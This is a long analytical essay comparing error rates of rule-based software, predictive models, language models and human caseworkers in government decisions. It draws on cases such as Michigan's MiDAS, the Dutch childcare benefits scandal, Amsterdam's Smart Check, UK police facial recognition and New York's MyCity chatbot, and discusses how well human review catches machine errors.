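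The state reviewed 22,427 of the cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). For a later batch of about 28,000 cases from the same period, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) gave a lower reversal rate, 47.5% of the cases reviewed that year. The difference between the two rates can't show what caused the errors unless the batches contained similar cases.

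WKAR (2017) reported that the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and began refunding US$20.8 million. The agency would have missed all of these cases if it had judged MiDAS only by appeals.

It is unclear whether MiDAS worked as its designers intended. Government Technology reports that officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with importing data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. If the import garbled the records, the program may have applied its rules correctly to false facts. A rules engine does the same when a model misreads a payslip. A separate federal lawsuit alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly income evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did, and treated people as fraudsters if they did not answer a questionnaire in time.

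The legal mistake is clearer. The agency treated a mismatch between an employer's records and a claimant's as proof of fraud, but fraud requires intent, and a mismatch can have many innocent causes. Officials can use a program that detects mismatches to decide which claims to investigate.

The agency could have discovered this within days by having one official check ten cases picked at random. If 93% of the findings were wrong, such a sample would have included at least seven wrong ones more than 99% of the time. Records obtained by reporters suggest that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped relying on the computer alone. People accused of fraud had less chance of working out what had gone wrong. In 2016 the state's Auditor General found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, 2016).

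The state fought the resulting class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, up to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that the claimants could receive damages. The parties then settled for US$20 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered about 3,000 people. A court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped.

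Fixed rules can also be too lenient if nobody updates them when the law changes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that nobody had programmed MiDAS to decide some kinds of fraud specific to the pandemic programmes, such as false eligibility documents. It therefore could not impose penalties in those cases.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Much of the financial damage in the Dutch scandal came from a repayment rule that officials could have applied by hand. But people often cite the scandal as a warning about algorithms, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concentrates on the tax authority's risk-scoring model.

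Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance and pay part of the costs themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, or if a signature was missing, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. In one case, a parent had paid €11,775.56 of €11,891 in childcare costs. The authority set the year's allowance at zero because of the missing €115.44. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, overturned that decision in April 2019, but only because the difference was so small.

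The law did not explicitly require this "all or nothing" approach, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that officials could reduce an allowance proportionately and should judge each case on its merits, although he thought the strict reading could be argued. The authority chose the strict reading, and the Council of State upheld it for years. Lawmakers had also left out a hardship clause. The cabinet argued, in effect, that the benefits office should run like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way.

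An official who said before 23 October 2019 that the repayments were lawful agreed with the highest court. On that day the court reinterpreted the same legislation, ruling that the authority could award an allowance to a parent who had paid part of the costs, and that it had to consider whether the consequences of its decision were disproportionate. An agency can therefore apply a fixed rule consistently and win in court for years, and still turn out to have misread the law.

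Officials made things worse by stopping the allowance for whole groups of parents who used a suspected childcare provider before investigating them individually. They assumed that about 80% of the parents in each group were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. The inquiry found no data to support those percentages.

The risk-scoring model, by contrast, learned from past applications and selected new ones for officials to check. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. From 2014 to 2019, officials checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected, according to a Dutch government analysis that covers both housing and childcare benefits.

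As claimed, the model did not decide anyone's entitlement, but the claim that its selection treated applicants lawfully was false. Officials decided entitlement, and Dutch government figures suggest they often did it badly. They sent 18,306 letters with questions to the childcare claimants the model had selected, and 7,946 got no response. In 6,699 cases, officials stopped the allowance without having sent a reminder.

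If the authority had scrapped the model and kept the strict rule, a parent picked for a random check could still have lost a year's allowance over €115. If it had instead kept the model and reclaimed only the unproven share, the same parent would have owed at most €115, but some parents would still have been more likely to face a check because of their nationality.

Many people experienced both harms. Of the childcare selections, 6,872 involved people later recognised as victims of the scandal, but this overlap does not show which harm did the damage. De Vries (2022), the minister responsible, told parliament that officials used the risk scores for more than selecting applications.

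Officials had several chances to stop the strict repayments, starting with the 2009 legal advice. In August 2013, staff at the social affairs ministry called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents who did not know that "free childcare" broke the rules. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on the treatment of 232 families, but the government regarded them as an isolated case until 2019. A second parliamentary inquiry also blamed the Council of State, which it said had known of the "disastrous consequences", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

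### The case for rules that people can read

Defenders of fixed rules can accept all of this and still argue that a rule's errors are easier to deal with than a language model's. People can read a fixed rule, challenge it and correct it for everyone at once.

Robodebt supports them to some extent. Anyone who knew about the averaging could use simple arithmetic to show why it was wrong, without testing it on thousands of cases. Amato said it was obvious how the department had arrived at her debt. If a language model had estimated the debt from her file, she would have had no formula to challenge, and the government could have said that her case was a rare mistake. Once the government gave in, it was able to cancel every debt based on averaging because it had records of where it had used the formula.

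The Dutch authority has found it harder to work out whom it wronged, partly because much depended on how individual officials had treated each parent. It has compensated 44,000 people. NL Times (2026) reports a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. If the claim is even roughly right, correcting many separate human judgments can produce many new errors.

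A fixed rule can also be corrected quickly. In 2023, computer systems in about 30 American states checked eligibility by household instead of by person when renewing Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Children often qualify at higher incomes than their parents, and as a result many children lost cover they were entitled to. At the end of August, federal officials told the states to look for the fault, and about three weeks later they announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their cover back.

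But somebody has to be able to see the rule. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a document that did not mention averaging, and Michigan's claimants received poor explanations. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions. These ideas are sensible and would cost little compared with Robodebt's settlements.

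Publishing the rule would not have been enough in the Netherlands, where the "all or nothing" approach lasted about a decade even though parents, officials and judges all knew about it. The benefits agency should therefore publish its coded rules and also pay an outside lawyer to trace each one to a provision of the law, before launch and after every change.

### Fixed rules that mostly worked

Inquiries investigate disasters, so these three cases can't show how often fixed rules fail. The American child tax credit better shows how such rules ordinarily perform. In 2021 the Internal Revenue Service paid part of the credit monthly, mostly by applying fixed rules to tax returns it already had. Its inspector general examined about 179 million payments made between July and November and found that 98% were correct. About 3.3 million payments, worth US$1.1 billion, went to people who should not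 have received them.

The 98% is a good result for a new programme of this size, but it leaves out eligible people who were missed. The inspector general found that 4.1 million eligible taxpayers did not get 8.3 million payments they were due, worth US$3.7 billion. The agency therefore failed to send roughly 4.5% of the payments it owed. Families could still claim the money on their next tax return, so a missed payment usually meant a delay rather than a permanent loss. The rule also only gave money out, and no computer mismatch led to an accusation of fraud.

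Manual work is also risky. The UK's National Audit Office attributed the underpayment of 134,000 pensioners partly to complicated rules and to a process that relied on caseworkers to notice when someone's pension should go up. A program that recalculated each person's pension after their spouse retired or died could have prevented many of those errors, if it had the right dates.

### Comparing the error rates

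An agency could settle much of this disagreement with an experiment that randomly assigns similar applications to rule-based software, caseworkers assisted by a model, or caseworkers working alone. Independent reviewers would then decide a random sample from each group again, without knowing who or what made the first decision. The samples would include applicants who never appealed, and the reviewers would report wrongful refusals separately from wrongful awards. They would need to review about 3,800 decisions in each group to reliably distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one.

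Even that experiment would probably miss the kind of failure that made Robodebt so damaging. A wrongly coded rule repeats the same error across many decisions, and thousands of correct decisions under one rule are little evidence that the next rule is coded correctly. Researchers would also have to follow many sets of rules across many agencies and record how often serious faults appear and how long they last.

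Whether caseworkers or rule-based software make fewer errors could depend on how long the comparison runs. Suppose caseworkers get 2% of decisions wrong every year. The software gets 1% wrong in a normal year, but once in 20 years a bad rule makes 30% of that year's decisions wrong.

| | Average error rate over 20 years |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | 2.0% |
| Software, if the bad rule lasts a year | 2.5% |
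| Software, if the agency fixes it within three months | 1.4% |

With these invented numbers, the software is better than the caseworkers if the agency fixes the fault within three months but worse if the fault lasts a year, and Robodebt lasted more than four years.

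## Do measured error rates hold in use?

Officials would have seen the fault in Robodebt if they had checked a few hundred demands against real payslips before sending them. Supporters of stated error rates therefore want agencies to test a system before relying on it. But a test helps only if its results predict what happens to real applicants. In several government systems, test results predicted some things well and others badly.

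### Rare fraud and false alarms

A test result can mislead people even when it holds exactly in use. Suppose 2% of the benefits agency's 200,000 claims are fraudulent, and a tool catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 186,200 | 196,000 |
| Total | 13,400 | 186,600 | 200,000 |

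About 27% of the 13,400 flagged claims are fraudulent. The tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants, but there are 49 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so most of the people it flags are honest.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common fraud is among the claims the tool examines. The same tool would perform like this on different caseloads:

| Claims that are fraudulent | Flagged claims that are fraudulent |
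| --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% |
| 7% | 58% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 0.2% | 3.5% |

Developers often train and test on data with far more fraud than an agency normally sees, because they need enough examples of it. A supplier could truthfully report that 95% of the claims its tool flagged in testing were fraudulent, and the agency would then find that 27% were in use. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the tool is right about 94.9% of claims, while a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98%.

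### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to test a predictive model before using it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the result, using figures the city calculated from its own records.

The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications on 15 pieces of information, none of which was gender or ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. City staff had previously done this screening by hand. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and reduce bias.

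The developers trained the model on past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, so any error rate measured how often the model disagreed with an investigator's judgment.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether the first model looked fair depended on the question:

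| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. When groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, an imperfect model generally cannot give them equal results on every row. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was reasonable, but another city could reasonably have chosen a different row and judged the same model differently.

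To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrong flags, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but the chance of finding something worth investigating barely changed from the manual process. In November, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

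A model trained mostly on suspicious applications will flag too many people when such applications are rare, and the city could have raised the threshold to flag fewer. The reversed bias is harder to explain. It may be partly due to chance, since three months is a short period, or the applicants may have changed.

Manual screening by staff showed the same pattern of bias as the pilot. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly investigated, and non-Dutch applicants appeared less likely than Dutch ones. But the model completely replaced manual screening during the three-month pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The city could have compared them by randomly assigning half of the applications to staff.

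Accounts of why the project ended differ. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot did well on its chosen measures, and the project ended because of concerns on the city council. The Participatieraad, a body representing the people most affected, had raised similar concerns about bias and personal data. Lighthouse Reports' detailed figures are better evidence about performance than the platform's general statement, but the politics probably mattered too, since a lower error rate would not have answered objections to the city's use of personal data.

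### Searching police photographs

Facial recognition is easier to test than welfare screening, because testers can know for certain who is in each photograph. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs.

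The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the pairs that score above a threshold. A false match here means the software returned someone when the person searched for was not in the database. With a higher threshold, the software returns fewer false matches but misses more of the right people.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
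| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

An official could honestly describe this software as making no false matches or as making them in a third of searches, depending on the threshold. The public does not know which description applies, because the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to name the current threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from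 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches must have been correct and others false, but nobody has published how many of each.

Even the row of zeros does not show that false matches would be rare in police use. Finding none in the test's 3,914 searches is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about 1 in 1,300. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million photographs, over 100 times as many as the test, and false matches rise roughly in proportion to the number of photographs while the rate is low. At that size, the rate could be about 8%. This calculation assumes that the searches were independent, which they were not, because each volunteer appeared in several. The test photographs were also mostly clear, while police may have only a blurred image from a security camera.

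The ICO, the data protection regulator, did not hear about the bias until late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In December 2025 the Home Office expected a replacement to be in operation during 2026. In November 2026, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gave the date as 2027, so police are presumably still using the old software. A spokesperson had earlier described the replacement as having "no statistically significant bias", but the November announcement calls it "without bias", a categorical claim that no sample of volunteers could prove.

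### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The newest test is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026). It uses video from 2022, in which volunteers among ordinary crowds walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times.

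At a threshold of 55, the software recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time. For a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people who are not on it.

The estimate of 1 in 5,700 comes from only seven false alerts, involving three people. The laboratory counted them with a watchlist of 180,000 and divided the rate by ten. Its results by group imply that five of the seven involved one Black woman. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 55 and called the software equitable, but a test with so few alerts could hardly have detected a difference. At a threshold of 45 there were 48 false alerts, and the false alert rate was 5.0% for Black women and zero for white women. A similar gap could easily exist at 55, with much lower rates.

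Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, commissioned a field test from the University of Cambridge. Researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of people on the watchlist (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*).

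It is not clear why the result was so much lower than 89%. The laboratory's volunteers walked in bright weather and were told not to look down at their phones, but their daily results ranged only from 84% to 93%. The cameras or the software version may also have mattered. An agency that relied on the laboratory's figure would have expected to miss about one wanted person in nine, but the system in Chelmsford missed one in two.

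The two tests also differed on bias. In both, the software recognised Black men most often, but only the Cambridge researchers found the difference statistically significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the force paused its deployments after the Cambridge results, waited for the laboratory's results, and then kept the threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told the force that lowering the threshold to 51 would find 1.7% more people but was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. The 1.7% estimate came from the laboratory's figures, not those from Chelmsford.

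Essex had earlier promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure from a test of another company's software. Thresholds from different products are not comparable, so Essex had no evidence for the promise.

False alerts have been rarer in use than one might expect from the laboratory's figures. After Essex Police resumed using the system in April 2026, it scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate, about six false matches would be expected with a watchlist of 1,800. London's police, who use different software, had 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

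Police can count false alerts because an officer usually stops the person and checks who she is. Nobody knows which wanted people walked past the cameras undetected, so counting those misses requires a test with planted volunteers, which is why the field test in Chelmsford was valuable.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of ten false alerts in London involved Black people, and that the police considered the imbalance not statistically significant. If the alerts were independent, eight out of ten would be within the range of chance only if nearly half of the people scanned were Black, compared with about 14% of Londoners. The areas where police put the cameras may differ greatly from London as a whole, but the police should publish who was scanned before asking people to accept that the imbalance is not significant.

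A low error rate does not make a system useful either. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

People are not very good at matching faces either. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White et al., 2014) reports that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. This supports the argument in *Policing Insight* that human observers make far more mistakes, but the officers compared one face with one photograph, which is a different task from comparing a whole crowd with 18,000 photographs, something no officer could do.

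### Eight ways to set up one model

The instructions an agency writes for a language model affect the model's answers. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model assigned one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008. Yorke compared the model's answers with human coders' labels under eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason first.

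Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across set-ups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different set-ups. For 17.9% of the questions, whether the label matched the human one depended on the set-up. If the benefits agency sorted appeals this way, more than one in six could be sorted correctly or incorrectly depending on how the instructions were worded.

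Some of the variation occurred even when the set-up stayed the same. Yorke ran one set-up five more times, and pairs of runs disagreed on 2.8% of labels on average. These repeats took place in September 2026, five months after the main test, and the provider could have altered the model in between, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the set-up from changes over time.

Agreement between set-ups was weak evidence that a label was correct. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. The human coders may sometimes have been wrong, or the question may have had two good answers. One MP asked about an underfunded refuge for women facing violence from their partners. The human coders filed this under law and crime, and three of the set-ups chose social welfare.

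Yorke also shows how an agency could improve its reported accuracy without improving the system. Keeping only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed raised the main set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. The UK government's testing framework gives, as an illustration, a pass mark of more than 80% acceptable outputs. An agency that dropped the disputed cases without saying so could raise a system's reported accuracy from well below such a mark to just under it.

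The rule for sending doubtful cases to a person was even less stable. Yorke flagged every answer for which the model's probability score was below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, this flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, which for the benefits agency would be between 1,800 and 82,000 applications a year. In the set-ups that reasoned first, the score may have come from a point before the final answer, so the result applies to this scoring method and does not show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. It does show that "staff review uncertain cases" means little until the agency states how many cases that is. The flagging rates also don't show whether reviewers would catch the errors.

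The study tested GPT-4o, an old model, on one task, and newer models would probably match the human labels more often. It also gives no figure for how often two human coders would have disagreed about the same questions, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o was less consistent than people.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

In a pilot with much higher stakes, the UK Home Office used a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts for caseworkers. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, published in April 2025, reports that the summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot.

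The 9% is a poor measure of how often a summary would mislead a caseworker. It combines missing references, which are a nuisance, with wrong facts, which could be dangerous. It also includes only the faults that somebody noticed. An invented fact is fairly easy to spot if the caseworker looks for it in the transcript, but a threat that the summary leaves out is much harder to notice. And because the faulty summaries were removed, the time saving was measured on a screened set, much like Yorke's 79.0%. In ordinary use, somebody would have to spend time on the screening.

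Saving time also doesn't guarantee good decisions. The Home Office could measure the effect on decisions by comparing caseworkers who get the summary with caseworkers who get only the transcript. Caseworkers without the summary would not set a high standard, since only about half of the asylum decisions that Home Office reviewers sampled in 2023–24 met the department's quality standard.

The models in this pilot are now at least a year and a half old. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office would need a new test to find out how many. An agency should not assume that the 9% has fallen to nearly zero.

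### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI service, in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling business owners to break the law. For example, it told landlords that they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

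The city replied that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers. The reporters' findings and the city's claim could both be true, because neither is an error rate. The reporters chose questions likely to expose mistakes, and the city didn't say how many answers were wrong. To estimate the error rate, the city could have drawn a few hundred real questions at random and had lawyers check the answers.

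It would also have needed to weigh errors by the harm they cause. A wrong answer about opening hours wastes a trip, but a landlord who believes the answer about vouchers may turn away many families. Those families never used the chatbot, so they could not have complained about it.

The city added warnings and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced he would shut it down to save money, calling it "functionally unusable". The underlying technology had improved a great deal by then, so the chatbot's record is poor evidence of how a new one would perform. The record also suggests that a city can run a public service for over two years without publishing its error rate.

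### Re-checking live cases

Agencies could settle much of this by publishing, for every system, both the error rate that testing predicted and the rate that independent reviewers found by re-checking random live cases. They should publish the prediction first, along with the model version, the threshold, the expected base rate and the expected range for each group.

Some of these checks need only a small sample. If the benefits agency fully investigated a random sample of 400 of its 13,400 flagged claims, it could estimate the share that were fraudulent to within about four percentage points. Missed fraud is harder to measure. Only about 1 in 470 unflagged claims is fraudulent, so a random sample of 400 would probably contain one fraudulent claim or none.

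To measure rare misses like these, the agency can plant cases, as the Cambridge researchers did with actors. It could add 200 invented fraudulent claims to the queue and count how many the tool flagged. Planted cases cover only the kinds of fraud that somebody thought of, so the agency would still need to check some unflagged claims at random.

The Home Office plans to require independent testing of police technology for bias and to create a watchdog that can seek a court order against a force that breaks the rules. Its announcement does not mention re-checks of live cases. Wilding and Boffey report that forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but that nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. Forces could find out by recording each search's threshold, the people it returned and whether any of them was the right person.

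Comparing one system's error rate in testing with its error rate in use would show only whether that system's test results held. If 50 agencies published both figures, buyers could see how far accuracy in use usually falls below accuracy in testing for different kinds of system. A benefits agency could then reduce a supplier's claimed accuracy by the usual gap before deciding whether to buy.

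## Does human review make an error-prone system safe?

An agency whose AI makes many errors can still call the system safe on the grounds that a human makes every decision. A human does make every decision at the benefits agency, where no refusal goes out without a caseworker's approval. But the caseworker protects applicants only if she notices when the AI is wrong.

### When a score counts as the decision

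SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and sends those scores to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not tell her how it had weighted the information used to calculate it. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

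In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) relied on a German court's finding that a low credit score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision, even if the bank formally decides whether to lend, so the GDPR's general ban on such decisions applies.

The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of it, and the bank generally could not give her one.

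The benefits agency both uses the AI and takes the decision, whereas the court stressed that OQ's case involved three parties. Still, the court's reasoning seems to apply to the agency. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone the AI recommends refusing, an applicant could argue that the recommendation was the decision.

She might struggle to prove it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the criticism that the court replaced the objective question of whether a human took part with the uncertain one of how much influence the machine had. Suppose the AI's recommendations are right 98% of the time. A perfect caseworker would catch every error and accept 98% of the recommendations. One who never opened a file would catch no errors and accept 100%, so it would be hard to tell the two apart by their agreement rates.

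### What oversight rules assume

Lawmakers have mostly relied on human oversight without asking for that kind of evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

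Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can get round the first by adding an official who approves everything. The second helps only if officials know when to overrule the algorithm, and they often don't. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. The third requires "meaningful" involvement, which none of the policies defines precisely.

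Green also worries that having a human in the process becomes an excuse for using a bad algorithm. The department behind the Allegheny child-welfare tool claimed that it would have few, if any, unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their discretion. An evaluation gave this claim some support, finding that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. Green wants agencies to show in writing, before they use an algorithm, that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval. He doesn't want them to remove the human.

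### Civil servants who ignored the algorithm

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without properly considering other evidence. Much of the research on it comes from aviation and health care. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for it in public administration and did not find it (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2021).

In three Dutch experiments, participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and told others that human experts had.

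| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The difference is statistically significant only among the civil servants, whose odds of following the score were about half as high when it came from an algorithm. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, which probably explains their distrust. Civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant difference.

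The second experiment found a different bias. Citizens of Dutch descent followed a low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (12.3%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.6%), regardless of the score's source. This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test. Civil servants followed a low score less often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (5.0%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3%). The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, or they may have given the answers they thought they should give.

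These results are encouraging about officials' independence, but they are weak evidence on whether caseworkers would catch an AI's mistakes. Each participant made only one decision, and the contradicting evaluation was right next to the score. A caseworker who sees an income of €1,820 has to open the payslip to discover that the correct figure is €1,280. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that perform well.

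*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people from the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggested that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk.

### Reviewers who check AI output

Researchers can plant errors to measure how well people catch them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they missed omissions about as often as wrong facts.

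In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors (55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest) and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. In alternate weeks, a language model suggested follow-up questions for claimants and employers, which the officials could edit. Quality reviewers, who did not know which questions had involved the AI, had no significant preference. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which was not statistically significant. All eight officials still rated it as useful, so an agency should not treat staff satisfaction as evidence that a system works.

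The trial did not measure how many errors the officials caught, and a trial that did could overstate how many they catch in their ordinary work. Reviewers preferred the questions that officials wrote unaided during the trial to those sent in the original cases by 56% to 26%. The officials in the trial may have been unusually skilled, they had no backlog, and they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

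AI advice can make caseworkers more accurate. In Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a chatbot improved benefits caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. But *Due Process on Hold* (2026), summarising a randomised trial, notes that chatbots help caseworkers when their advice is accurate. Caseworkers may still follow the advice when it is wrong.

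### What remains after review

Suppose the AI gets 2% of the benefits agency's 200,000 yearly applications wrong, or 4,000, and caseworkers catch half of those errors. Review then cuts the error rate to 1%, but 2,000 people a year still get a wrong decision that a caseworker has approved.

Caseworkers can also introduce errors by overruling the AI when it is right. If the AI's error rate is e, and caseworkers catch a share c of its errors but wrongly overrule a share f of its correct results, the final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. With f at 1%, caseworkers would add 1,960 errors to the 2,000 they missed, so review would barely reduce the total number of errors. An agency therefore has to measure both c and f.

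### When errors become rare

The catch rate also depends on how often errors occur. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that data labelers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In one experiment, when 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Most AI errors at a benefits agency would be much rarer than that. About a quarter of the ratings that *EduPanel*'s experts checked were wrong, so their 44% catch rate may be optimistic for ordinary office work.

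With invented catch rates, the effect on the benefits agency might look like this:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Errors a year before review | Errors a year after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 70% | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| 2% | 50% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 1,000 | 700 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 200 | 180 |

A better AI still means fewer wrong decisions in this example. But if the agency measured a 50% catch rate with the old model, then bought one with a 0.5% error rate, it would expect 500 errors to get through, but 700 would. In the last row, caseworkers review 200,000 applications to catch 20 errors.

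Adding reviewers does not always help. In the labelling experiments, combining several people's judgments usually reduced the miss rate, but not where individuals missed more than half of the targets. If each reviewer usually misses an error, a majority vote will usually miss it too. The agency could instead let any one reviewer stop a case, although this would produce more false alarms.

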